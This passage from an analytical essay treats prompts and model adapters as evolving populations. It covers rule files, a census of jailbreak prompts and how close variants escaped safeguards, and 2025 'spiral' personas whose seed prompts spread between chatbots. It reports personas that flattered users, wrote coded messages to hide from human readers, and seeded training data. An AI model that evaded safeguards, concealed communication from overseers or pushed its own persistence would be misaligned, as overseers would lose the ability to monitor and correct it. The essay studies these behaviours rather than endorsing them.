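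Some parts of a prompt change far more often than others. Of the edits to particular parts, 60.4% were to instructions and constraints on how to do the task, and only two (0.2%) were to the statement of the task itself. Genomes show a similar pattern, in which essential sequences change little over long periods.

A partial edit can leave a prompt contradicting itself. One developer cut the code a model should write at a time from 400 lines to 150, but left in a later sentence asking for the next 400 lines. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 such contradictions, in about 1.2% of the changed prompts. By contrast, mutations in the working code of Hintze's self-replicating models were nearly always fatal. The comparison is loose because people choose their edits, but a model can often still use a flawed prompt, while a computer stops at a flawed line of code, so the fitness landscape is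 probably much smoother for prompts than for code.

Developers seldom test how editing a prompt changes a model's answers. Of 101 projects that had documented their prompt changes, only seven had tests or sample inputs that Tafreshipour and colleagues could use to compare the answers before and after a change.

Cai and colleagues approximated the effect of a rule by checking whether the project's files complied with it. For 160 rules, average compliance rose from 49.1% over the five commits (saved changes) before an update to 72.1% afterwards. It peaked at 76.0% in the commit that contained the update, then fell to about 65% four or five commits later. Developers may have corrected the code in that same commit, so the rise may not be due entirely to the model following the rules.

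### Why old instructions stay

People don't seem to edit rule files by keeping the instructions that help and deleting the others, which would allow selection to act inside a single file. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the average file more than tripled its number of instructions over its lifetime. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% went in wholesale rewrites, defined as commits that removed at least three quarters of a file.

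Outside such rewrites, the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti estimates that the chance of deletion halves about every 3.1 commits. If people delete 6% of instructions at the first commit after writing them, they delete 4.8% of those left at the second, 3.8% at the third, and so on. An instruction's chance of surviving every later commit is then 0.94 × 0.952 × 0.962 × …, or about 74%, close to Chakrabarti's own estimate of 74.5%. If the rate stayed at 6%, fewer than 5% of instructions would be left after 50 commits.

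Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a line. Removing it might bring back an old problem, and to find out, they would have to test the line in combination with all the others. Some of the evidence fits this explanation, since authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Cai and colleagues also found that developers correcting the AI's mistakes mostly added a new rule instead of changing an old one.

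An experiment by Chakrabarti supports the explanation more directly. AI models maintained prompts for tasks with hidden requirements, and some of the models could read notes on why each instruction was there. After 51 rounds, prompts maintained with the notes were 1.4% larger than a reference set of instructions, while those maintained without them were 211.3% larger. Both kinds met 44.0% of the requirements, so about two thirds of the instructions in the longer prompts could have been removed without lowering the score.

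Many lines in a system prompt or rule file persist because nobody dares to remove them, so a line's age is a poor guide to its value. Selection on these lines is weak, and a project that copies the file copies them too.

### Jailbreak prompts as a population

A jailbreak prompt is meant to make a model produce material that its developer trained it to refuse. Users share these prompts because they work, and developers try to stop them from working.

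Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large census in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord chat servers, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The 131 jailbreak "communities" reported in the census are clusters of similar texts, not groups of people.

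Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days and produced nine prompts each on average.

Reddit and Discord carried most of the jailbreak prompts until August 2023. From September, at least three quarters came from websites that collect prompts. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked first appeared on Discord. The two findings are compatible if people develop new prompts in chat groups, and websites then store and spread them.

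One of the most effective prompts in the 2023 census had been online for more than 240 days, but a prompt may stop working while its text is still online. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, 70.9% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested on it succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The text was still copied with perfect fidelity, but most of the prompts now rarely produced the original effect.

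These success rates don't measure how many copies remained in circulation after the update, because a website can keep listing prompts that no longer work. JailbreakChat, one of the sources in the census, stopped updating after May 2023. In 2025, *PrompTrend* measured average success rates of 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub, though on different models and tests.

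### Descent or independent invention

If two prompts are similar, one may have been copied from the other, or both from a third. Different people may also have written them independently to solve the same problem, as birds and bats separately evolved wings. Clusters of similar texts, like the 131 in the jailbreak census, don't show which of these happened.

Two developers who ask the same language model for a rule file may also get almost the same sentences without ever seeing each other's projects. In Zarzycki's census, 17.7% of instructions first appeared in a commit that carried an AI tool's mark. 15.8%, including some of the same instructions, had a generator's signature, usually the fixed opening line that Claude Code writes when a user asks it to set up a project.

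Such files have a common origin, but improvements made in one project don't reach the others. The generator produces many files, most of which may never be copied themselves. After Zarzycki excluded projects with generator signatures or text inserted by tools, 104 projects (1.7%) still shared a paragraph with projects belonging to at least two other owners. In total, 32 projects contained the same set of guidelines for how agents should behave. These are better candidates for copying between people, although they too may have come from a single published source.

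Scholars who edit ancient manuscripts use shared mistakes to detect copying. Two scribes may agree on a correct reading for many reasons, but if they make the same odd mistake in the same place, one probably copied the other or both copied the same faulty text. This method could also work on prompts, since many contain mistakes. Li and colleagues found at least one spelling error in 55.2% of the prompts they examined.

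Arbitrary details are just as useful for detecting copying. The web version of the Cursor rule gives PixelViewer.tsx as an example file name. If that name appeared in the rules of a project with no pixel viewer, copying would be the obvious explanation.

GitHub's dated histories can show which version came first, though tracing a file by its path fails when somebody renames it. People who share prompts rarely declare their sources. Of the 67 prompt collections that Li and colleagues identified, only five credited any authors, whereas people who upload models to Hugging Face can at least name the parent model in a tag.

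*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treated a jailbreak prompt as a copy if its first 150 characters matched those of one of 76 known prompts from JailbreakChat. The matches are convincing because independent authors would rarely write the same 150 characters. But the rule misses any descendant with a new opening, and it can't show how much the rest of the prompt has changed.

Prompts that an AI may have written can share a phrase without one being copied from the other. To estimate how often this happens, one could ask the same model for 500 rule files and count how many contain the phrase. Finding it in two projects is weak evidence of copying if 100 of the files contain it, but strong evidence if none do.

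### Usefulness and a host that fights back

Selection on rule files is weak partly because when an agent writes good code, it is hard to tell whether a given rule helped. Opposite rules can also coexist, because each project can keep its own. Among projects with rules on commit messages, about 7% forbid the agent to credit itself as an author and about 3% require it.

Someone who tries a jailbreak prompt, by contrast, usually learns at once whether the model refused. JailbreakChat let its users vote on which prompts worked. With such quick feedback, a change in the host model can rapidly alter which prompts are common. Suppose an update cuts a leading prompt's success rate from 50% to 5%, while a rare variant still succeeds half the time, and people copy each in proportion to its success. The ratio of the variant to the leading prompt then rises tenfold each round, so the variant goes from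 1% of copies to about 50% in two rounds.

A prompt may also become less successful as it becomes common, because developers are most likely to notice and block widely used prompts. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, and it is one reason parasites and their hosts can keep evolving without either gaining a lasting advantage. The evidence for it in jailbreak prompts is indirect. Shen and colleagues inferred from the November 2023 results that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. They also found that variants that differed from the most effective prompts in about a tenth of their words succeeded 85.7% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the originals, so close variants of a blocked prompt could escape the safeguard, at least on that model.

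*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) argues that jailbreaking is not an escalating arms race. In large sets of real conversations, jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Users' strategies stayed much the same while models' output became less toxic. The paper concludes that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks can get and that defences are improving faster than attacks.

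The fall in toxic output supports the claim about defences. The lack of growing complexity is weaker evidence about evolution, because a population can replace all its members without becoming more complex. Influenza strains regularly replace one another, for example, but this winter's virus is no more complex than last winter's. The limit also applies to prompts that people write by hand, and algorithms can now generate and test variants too.

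Rule files also face changes in their hosts, but nobody makes those changes to defeat them. Cursor declared the .cursorrules format obsolete in February 2025, and Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in September 2026. Of the projects that adopted instruction files, 73.7% started with CLAUDE.md alone in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 17.1% from May 2026. In 396 projects, people turned an existing CLAUDE.md into a pointer to AGENTS.md and typically moved the old instructions across.

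## The seed prompts of the 2025 "spiral" personas

Jailbreak prompts spread because users want the output they unlock. In 2025 a different kind of prompt, meant to bring out a character, began to spread on Reddit and Discord. The character usually claimed to have woken up inside the chatbot, talked about consciousness and recursion, and kept returning to the image of a spiral. Some users who encountered it posted short prompts, called seeds, to make other people's chatbots produce it too.

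The AI researcher Adele Lopez described the episode at length in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She called these characters spiral personas, where a persona is the character a language model plays in a conversation. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a small number over the next few months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. The vast majority began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

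GPT-4o was nearly a year old by then, so Lopez looked for a cause in its updates. Users often credited a feature released on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past conversations, and many people blamed an overly flattering version released on 28 April. Both came after the rise had begun, so she mainly suspects an update from 27 March.

### Seeds, spores and manifestos

Typically, a user came to believe in April that an entity had emerged in their conversations. In May they introduced it on Reddit, with a few words of their own and a long statement by the model. By June the pair, which users called a dyad, had a project, and by July the model was writing nearly all the account's comments. Lopez notes that the timing and order varied a lot.

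Making seeds was one such project. A seed is usually a paragraph or two that describes or evokes a persona, often written to look like program code. Dyads designed and tested seeds before posting them. A spore is a fuller record of one persona that lets its user restore that persona in a new conversation or on another company's model. Most people kept their spores to themselves. Dyads also wrote long manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting their ideas into the training data of future models.

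A spore must reproduce its effect more faithfully than a seed, because it has to bring back the same persona, while a seed succeeds if it brings out any spiral persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, and they produced the right sort of persona about half the time. A few attempts judged by one person can't give a reliable rate, but they suggest that seeds kept some of their effect on a new model.

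Some dyads exchanged messages made entirely of emoji and alchemical symbols. Lopez gave one of these messages to several models and asked what it meant. Most found similar themes, such as freedom of thought and the need for community. Kimi K2 read it partly as advice not to store living ideas like canned goods, and Claude Sonnet 4 said it had no meaning. Lopez judged that the meaning came through poorly, even though every model received the same symbols.

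### How Lopez found her cases

Lopez read hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit. She worked by hand, without AI help, in case a model sabotaged the work. According to *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026), she counted about 10,000 cases for 2025 on Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X.

This method finds people who post in public, so it can't show how common the personas were among all users, or how many people encountered one and ended the chat. Lopez found few full transcripts and mostly relied on what users said afterwards about how their persona began. She also noticed that certain alchemical triangles are a good sign of a spiral persona. Searching for such signs makes cases easier to find, but it will also make the personas look more alike than they are.

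The link with GPT-4o also needs to be corrected for how much the model was used. Lopez uses an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT queries. At that share, it would account for most ChatGPT cases even if every model were equally prone to them. The sudden start in April is better evidence that something about this model mattered. Lopez also lists drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group she can't say how much any of them raised the risk.

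Nobody in this account traced the seeds, which is the largest gap for the question of evolution. Lopez shows that people wrote, tested and shared them, but not how many copies each seed left or whether some left more because of their wording. Public posts also aren't enough to establish which personas descended from others. Users were sometimes upset to find what they took to be their own insights on a stranger's page, and Lopez infers that the main themes arose independently in most cases.

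### The pattern and its symptom

Lopez treats the persona as the agent in these cases and calls it a parasite when it harms the user. Raymond Douglas takes up the comparison in *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026) and argues that the parasite, or replicator, would be a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people. He considers the persona only a symptom of that pattern, as a cough is a symptom of a cold.

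He compares the pattern to a virus, and then to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins take on its shape. Prions can also appear without infection, which fits Lopez's evidence that many personas arose without a seed.

A persona's apparent intentions are therefore a poor guide to the pattern behind it. Suppose one seed produces a boastful persona and another produces a gentle one that says it fears being forgotten. If users who meet the gentle one are three times as likely to share its seed, that seed will become common, even though neither the persona nor its users were trying to outcompete anything. A friendly persona can thus belong to a pattern that selection has shaped for spread. Expressions of distress could become common in the same way, whether or not they reflect real suffering. Douglas concludes that personas' good intentions are not enough to make them safe, but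 not that people should ignore what they ask for.

Douglas's distinction resembles the one between a file and its effect, but his pattern is less precisely defined than a file. A seed that someone copies word for word has a clear parent, but one that a persona writes after a month of conversation does not, and neither does a system prompt drawn from ten others. The pattern may also change at each step from text to model to person and back.

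Some readers thought the comparison with parasites left out people's reasons for spreading the texts. One commenter on Lopez's post imagined a study of Christianity that treated scripture as an infectious style of writing and never mentioned that Christians believe it. People who think a persona is a suffering mind have an obvious reason to post its messages. Another reader replied that copying works the same way whether or not the beliefs are true. The first commenter answered that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people pass them on.

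That last point is right, and it fits a Darwinian account, because beliefs can be part of why one seed has higher fitness than another. Lopez herself thinks many users acted partly from an inflated sense of importance that the model had encouraged.

### How the route of spread affects harm

Parasites differ in how much they harm their hosts, a property biologists call virulence. A parasite may spread faster by taking more from its host, but a host that dies or stops moving too soon has less chance to pass it on. The level of harm that best helps a parasite spread therefore depends on how it gets from one host to the next.

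Suppose one persona leads its user to share its seed twice a week for a year, and another leads its user to do so five times a week but leaves them unable to continue after two months. The first seed gets about 104 copies and the second about 43. When spread depends on a long relationship, selection should therefore favour personas that do little harm, or even some good.

Douglas expects more harm when users spread a pattern by posting in forums, because the user needs to function only long enough to post. Selection could favor more or less visible harm here, since a visibly unwell person persuades fewer people but a dramatic breakdown attracts attention. A pattern that spreads through training data can do the most harm to its user and still spread, because it no longer depends on the author once a manifesto is online. If models pass a pattern directly to one another, nothing selects against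 harm to humans, though that doesn't mean harm would increase.

This argument requires separate lines that each specialise in one route. But in Lopez's account, a single dyad might keep up a close relationship, post seeds, run a forum and write for future training data within a few months. A trait that helped on one route could hurt on another, so selection on harm would be weak or inconsistent.

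The routes also differ in how well they worked. Many spiralist accounts drew little or no engagement, according to an article in *The Verge* cited in Brinsa's *A Religion With No Church* (2026), and some seemed to be writing more for future models than for people. Even a little text can sometimes reach a model. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an eye disease that academics invented in 2024 and put into two obviously bogus papers, which chatbots later cited as real. However, a chatbot with web search could find such papers without being trained on them. Training is also a slow route, because each round has to wait for a new model.

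### Selection or a common source

One reader of *Persona Parasitology* replied that these personas do not evolve by Darwinian selection. Developers produce a model's behaviour by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model predicts better or earns more reward. Copying the finished weights introduces no errors, so there is no variation for selection to act on.

The objection is sound for GPT-4o's weights, but people copied the seed prompts separately from the weights and could edit the prompts, which supplies directed variation.

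A second commenter's version of the objection is harder to answer. Training for user approval may have taught GPT-4o to produce vaguely spiritual text whenever a receptive user steered it that way. Thousands of users would then meet similar personas because they were all talking to the same model, and the seed prompts would have little effect.

As in epidemiology, the two accounts can be separated by the average number of further cases each case causes. Suppose that in one month 100 personas appear without a seed, and that each case leads to an average of 0.2 further cases through seeds. Those lead to 0.2 each in turn, and the total is 100 + 20 + 4 + …, or 125. Seeds do spread in this example, but the outbreak ends soon after the spontaneous cases stop. If each case led to an average of 1.1 others, the outbreak would keep growing without any spontaneous cases. Rabies in humans follows the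 first pattern, because people catch it from animals and almost never from each other.

Lopez's evidence leans towards a common source for most cases. They began suddenly among users of one model, soon after an update, and she says GPT-4o was nearly the only model to produce spiral personas unprompted. However, users in the few transcripts she found had often started with a seed prompt. Both origins clearly occurred, but nobody has published how many new cases each case caused, which would settle which origin was more common.

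A model could also produce a well-adapted seed without selection by working out what would persuade a reader, with no trial and error across users. A reply in the same discussion compares the likely mixture of reasoning and selection to human customs for preparing food, which people improved partly by thinking and partly by keeping what worked, often without knowing why.

### Moving a persona to another model

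In April 2026, researchers tested how much of a persona survives a move to a different host. Their study, a companion to the longer paper *The Artificial Self*, appears among the posts of Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague. The researchers took an "awakened" persona from Reddit, with its system prompt, and trained a copy of GPT-4o to support it. This model, in character, then specified what a successor should preserve. The researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o to that specification and called it the first model's offspring.

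To test how alike the original and its offspring were, they asked both the same 50 questions. The original then saw each pair of answers with the labels shuffled and had to pick its own. It picked correctly 29 times out of 50 against the offspring, which had the same system prompt. When both answers came from the original, it chose the one labelled as its own 26 times, as expected from guessing.

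Guessing would produce a result at least that far from the expected 25 about a third of the time. But 50 trials are too few to show that the two were indistinguishable. The result is compatible with a true recognition rate from about 44% to 72%, and at the upper end the original would recognise itself fairly well.

Other comparisons show how much the prompt contributed. When the offspring answered without the system prompt, the original picked its own answer 49 times out of 50, so training alone had not given the offspring the persona's voice. When an untrained GPT-4o answered with the prompt, the original picked its own answer only 11 times and mistook the untrained model's answer for its own the other 39.

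The researchers argue that personas aren't just prompts, because pasting a conversation into another model doesn't reliably bring back the same character. Their own test gives this claim mixed support. A score of 11 is too far from 25 to be luck, so the trained and untrained models answered differently and the weights had some effect. But an untrained model given only the prompt passed as the original more often than the original itself did. By this measure, most of what made the persona recognisable came from the prompt.

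The weights mattered more in a second test, in which models without a system prompt rated seven possible identities from −2 to +2. Untrained GPT-4o gave the awakened persona −0.5, and the offspring gave it +2. Training had evidently made the model more inclined to adopt the persona, even though the prompt still supplied the voice. A model with that inclination can produce the persona without a seed prompt, as Lopez reports of GPT-4o.

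The researchers also trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the original distinguished itself from this version in 26 of 50 trials. They did not run the recognition test on an untrained Llama with the prompt, so the prompt may again explain most of the result. The result also depends on how the instructions are worded. Under an earlier wording, the original preferred the Llama version's answers to its own 74% of the time, apparently because they were more exaggerated. The researchers then added a warning against caricature.

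A model was the judge in both tests. Users who had talked to one persona every day for months might notice differences that don't show up in 50 short answers.

### How the wave ended

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it. OpenAI also trained its models not to support awakened personas, and later began routing suspicious conversations to a different model. In February 2026 it permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, despite more protests.

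Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably from August 2025. Many users went back to posting about their earlier interests, in their own words. GPT-4o was unavailable for only a few days that month, so its withdrawal can't fully explain the decline. But it came back only for paying users, and many users suspected that OpenAI had weakened it. Most people who opened ChatGPT after that were using a host model less likely to produce a spiral persona.

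The seeds remained online. As with jailbreak prompts that stopped working after an update, people could still copy the text perfectly, but its effect faded. Changing the host model stopped most spontaneous cases and probably also reduced the number of new cases each seed caused. The wave's end therefore shows that seeds could not sustain it on the remaining models, but not whether they could have done so on GPT-4o in the spring.

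Some users tried to keep GPT-4o as the host for their personas. Fortune found people setting it up for themselves in February through OpenAI's API, which lets outside programs use its models. The versions still available there dated from 2024, before the update that Lopez suspects, and one user who had tested them all said they lacked the emotional pull of the retired version. Other people moved their AI companions to Claude. Observers who followed these accounts reported that many settled in easily, but most of these users had AI romantic partners or invented characters, and few had posted pages of alchemical symbols.

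A parasite that depends on one host species is always at risk of losing it. The spiral personas faced a greater risk than parasites in nature because one company controlled every copy of their host and could change them all on the same day. The Prague researchers note that suppression also depended on OpenAI's willingness to train against these personas, and on other developers not offering models where they could persist. Suppression would have been much harder with an open-weight host, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Lopez expects spiral personas to survive on such models.

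### Four predictions for late 2026

Douglas listed four things that should happen if the comparison with parasites is a good one, and said what would count against them.

He expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, some suited to long relationships and others to rapid spread on a particular platform. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Descriptions so far suggest that it is uniform. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, from August 2026, reports that imagery in these communities has converged around the spiral, and Brinsa describes a single doctrine that its followers spread through posts, newsletters, books and custom bots. But both draw on Lopez's work, so they may partly describe the situation in 2025.

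There may also have been too little time, a possibility Douglas allowed for. About 18 weeks passed between the start of April and the first withdrawal of GPT-4o. At one round of copying a week, a strain with a 10% advantage per round would have grown from 1% of the population to about 5%. It would have needed an advantage of about 29% to reach half the population.

He also predicted that features that help a pattern spread, such as a wish for continuity and calls for AI rights, would persist, while surface features such as spirals would drift. He added that spirals might also be useful. The spiral was still the central image a year later, so the prediction has done badly without that caveat.

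In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite prompts and kept those that spread best between AI agents. Talk of persistence, resonance, echoes and mirrors kept recurring, largely regardless of what the prompts promoted. Prompts could spread without it, and it may reflect associations in the model that did the rewriting. The content of the prompts was less durable. In one chain of agents, a message about AI rights lost its stance on rights and kept only the idea of minds that recognise one another, and other messages also changed as they spread. These results fit Douglas's view that what helps transmission lasts longest. They also show that the same imagery can appear repeatedly without common descent.

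The third prediction was that if companies suppressed the personas, evasive variants would appear within months. Companies did suppress them, and the wave subsided. One commenter on Douglas's post saw no new cases forming at scale after GPT-4o was gone. Lopez had found some dyads writing in code to hide from human readers, but that was in 2025, before most of the suppression. In the laboratory, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's instructions prevented nearly all spread, and that prompts evolved against the warning still failed. The prediction looks wrong on this evidence, although observers may have missed variants that evade detection well.

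Douglas's last prediction, and the one he was least sure of, was that harm would split, with many nearly harmless cases, some severe ones and fewer in between. In *Mind Viruses*, harmful prompts spread less well than benign ones, but mainly because models refused them, whereas his argument concerns people who become too unwell to pass a pattern on. Testing the prediction would require rating the harm in comparable samples of cases from 2025 and 2026, including cases that users never post about.

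## LoRA adapters on public model hubs

Unlike a prompt, which changes a model's input text, an adapter changes the numbers the model computes with. People can't write these numbers by hand, so nearly all new adapters come from training. This affects how adapters vary and whether they descend from one another.

### How low-rank adaptation works

A model's weights form large grids of numbers called matrices, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original matrix, *W*<sub>0</sub>, as it is and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as the original. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, write the result as

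*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + *sBA*,

where *s* sets the strength of the change. The rank, *r*, is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*. A low rank saves space, but it limits the adapter to *r* independent ways of changing that layer's output.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as the full matrix.

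Training normally starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains. *BA* is then zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. LoRA often performs worse on the new task than full fine-tuning, but the model loses less of its earlier ability.

LoRA adapter files are small compared with the models they modify. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) lists six adapters for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama models, ranging from 13 to 640 megabytes. Each full model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

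Adapters also take little data and money to train. An image adapter can learn a style or subject from as few as 10 to 20 pictures, according to *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024). In *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026), Kumaresan paid a total of $44.21 for four training runs, each a little over four hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Each run trained 16 adapters, so each adapter cost about 70 cents. The base model had only about 150 million parameters, and an adapter for a larger model would cost more. By comparison, Hintze's 600-million-parameter offspring cost $100 to $200.

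### The populations on Hugging Face and Civitai

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRAs, according to Liu and colleagues, including more than 1,000 for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct alone. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, had 221,304 adapters and 9,948 standalone models in January 2025. That is about 22 adapters for each standalone model.

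People probably train far more adapters than they publish. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a case study by the cloud computing company Runpod, in which Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs a month. If that is right, Civitai trained almost four times as many adapters in a month as it listed in January 2025. Some selection therefore happens in private, when people try an adapter and decide whether to share it.

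On a commercial image service, the top 5% of LoRA adapters accounted for 53.5% of uses, according to *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026). Downloads on Hugging Face, across all kinds of model, are even more concentrated, though the comparison is rough because uses and downloads are different measures. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 2,875 models, about 0.3% of those with at least 200 downloads, received 49.6% of downloads.

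No single adapter dominates. *Stylus* (2024) collected 76,000 adapters, and the most popular had only 0.5% of all downloads, though that was still about 380 times the average adapter's share.

Much of an adapter's success depends on its subject. In the *Stylus* collection, 70% of adapters depicted characters or celebrities. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, 80% of them LoRAs. These models came from 2,804 uploaders and had almost 15 million downloads. An adapter of a newly famous actor may spread quickly even if it is mediocre. Popularity is therefore a better guide to quality among adapters with the same subject than across different subjects.

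Users also can't easily inspect the adapters they download. *Customization under Fire* notes that they typically go by preview pictures, titles and ratings. An uploader who picks flattering previews therefore gains an advantage that doesn't come from the weights. The popularity of adapters also changes fast, with a turnover of 54.5% every 12 hours on the commercial service. This figure measures turnover in use and doesn't measure how quickly people make new adapters from old ones.

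### Most adapters start afresh

An adapter trained in the normal way inherits no weights from earlier adapters, because its own weights start as random values and zeros. Hugging Face lists the base model as its parent. According to Laufer and colleagues, the image model FLUX.1-dev has more declared children than any other model on the site, but sharing a base model does not make adapters descendants of one another.

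An adapter can have other adapters as parents if someone makes it by training an existing adapter further or merging several. Laufer and colleagues found that adapters are far less likely than fine-tuned models to have offspring, and that merges are rarer than other kinds of descent. Nobody seems to have published a count of adapters that started from other adapters. A count based on declared records would be incomplete, because fewer than 30% of Hugging Face models name any parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

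The weights might give better evidence of whether one adapter descends from another. The matrix *A* starts as random numbers, so it should differ between two independently trained adapters, while an adapter that continued another's training should still resemble it. However, training software that always uses the same random seed would give unrelated adapters the same starting values. Similar weights can also reflect similar content. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* found that weights alone can distinguish fine differences in artistic style.

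The share of adapters with adapter parents decides how much selection can achieve. Let *q* be the average quality of current adapters, measured in points above a freshly trained one. Suppose that people build only on adapters 10 points better than the current average, and that the offspring keep the whole advantage. If a fraction *f* of new adapters descend in this way and the rest start afresh, the next average is *f*(*q* + 10). Over many rounds it settles at

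*q* = 10*f*/(1 − *f*).

If 5% of adapters have adapter parents, the average never rises more than about half a point, however long the process runs. The limit is 10 points at 50% and 90 points at 90%. Adapters without adapter parents have the same effect as a constant stream of immigrants into an animal population, which can swamp adaptation to local conditions.

If the true share is low, as the evidence suggests, selection on public hubs mostly changes how many people use each finished adapter, and improvements don't build up from one adapter to the next.

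Training data may have longer lines of descent than the adapters. Someone can reuse a set of pictures, remove the bad ones and train again, and the new adapter inherits from the old one through the data. These lines are hard to trace. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of how to find adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material, examined 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting site and found that fewer than a quarter had detailed training records.

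### Merging as recombination

The simplest way to merge two adapters is to add both products to the original matrix, giving *W*<sub>0</sub> + *B*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sub>2</sub> if both have a strength of 1. Two adapters of rank 16 can be combined exactly into one of rank 32 by placing *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> side by side and stacking *A*<sub>1</sub> on top of *A*<sub>2</sub>. Adding the *B*s and the *A*s separately gives a different result, because (*B*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>2</sub>)(*A*<sub>1</sub> + *A*<sub>2</sub>) also contains *B*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>2</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub>, which neither parent had.

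For an input *x*, the merged adapters change the layer's output by *B*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *B*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sub>2</sub>*x*. If *A*<sub>2</sub>*x* is zero, the second adapter has no effect and the first works as before. A merge can therefore keep both effects when the adapters act on different inputs. The adapters interfere when both act on the same input and push the output in conflicting directions. In a real model, a small disturbance in one layer can grow in the next, so people have to test a merge to know whether it works.

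Aharon and colleagues merged four public adapters, for mathematics, coding, general language tasks and medicine, into Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. They then tested the model on standard sets of school mathematics and programming problems.

| Adapters added | Mathematics solved | Programming solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| All four at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| All four at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |

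Halving the strength of each adapter prevented the loss in mathematics but only part of the loss in programming. A more complex method, which drops small changes and settles conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down, did about as well.

These results are better evidence of how well the model kept its old abilities than of whether the merge combined new ones, because the adapters had few benefits to combine. Used alone, the coding adapter slightly lowered the programming score. The mathematics adapter alone cut the school mathematics score by 4.7 points and raised the score on a harder set by one point, which is within the margin of error. Subtracting half of the mathematics adapter while adding the other three at full strength gave a school mathematics score of 67.2%, higher than adding all four.

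Liu and colleagues tested recombination on a larger scale, with 958 adapters users had made for the same Llama model. For each of 62 tasks, they used 100 examples to choose and weight the adapters. The unmodified model averaged 46.7%, and a new adapter trained on the 100 examples averaged 65.7%. Their best merge of that new adapter with public ones reached 67.5%.

They then replaced the public adapters with random numbers of similar size, and the merge still reached 67.2%. Most of the small gain therefore didn't come from what the public adapters had learned. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra adapters mainly helped prevent overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its few training examples.

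Merging worked better when Liu and colleagues used adapters they had trained themselves on closely related tasks. As they removed the most relevant adapters, the benefit shrank to about what random numbers gave. Gilestro's merged models could outperform every parent, but a collection of unrelated public adapters seldom contains adapters that are so useful to merge.

Users of image services also combine adapters for a single request, without saving the result. On the commercial service, more than 99.8% of possible adapter pairs were never used. A combination leaves no offspring unless someone saves and shares the merged file.

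### What happens when the base model changes

An adapter made for one base model won't load on a new one whose matrices have different dimensions. If the dimensions match but the values differ, the adapter will load, but it may not have the effect its maker intended because its corrections were fitted to the old values.

Aharon and colleagues found an adapter that was listed on its web page as suitable for Llama 3.1 but had been trained on Llama 3. When they added it to their four-adapter merge at full strength, the school mathematics score fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. A quick comparison of outputs on ten short prompts had not revealed the problem. They attribute the drop to the mismatch, but this adapter's changes were also nearly three times as large as those of the strongest adapter in the merge. Running it on Llama 3 would help separate the two explanations.

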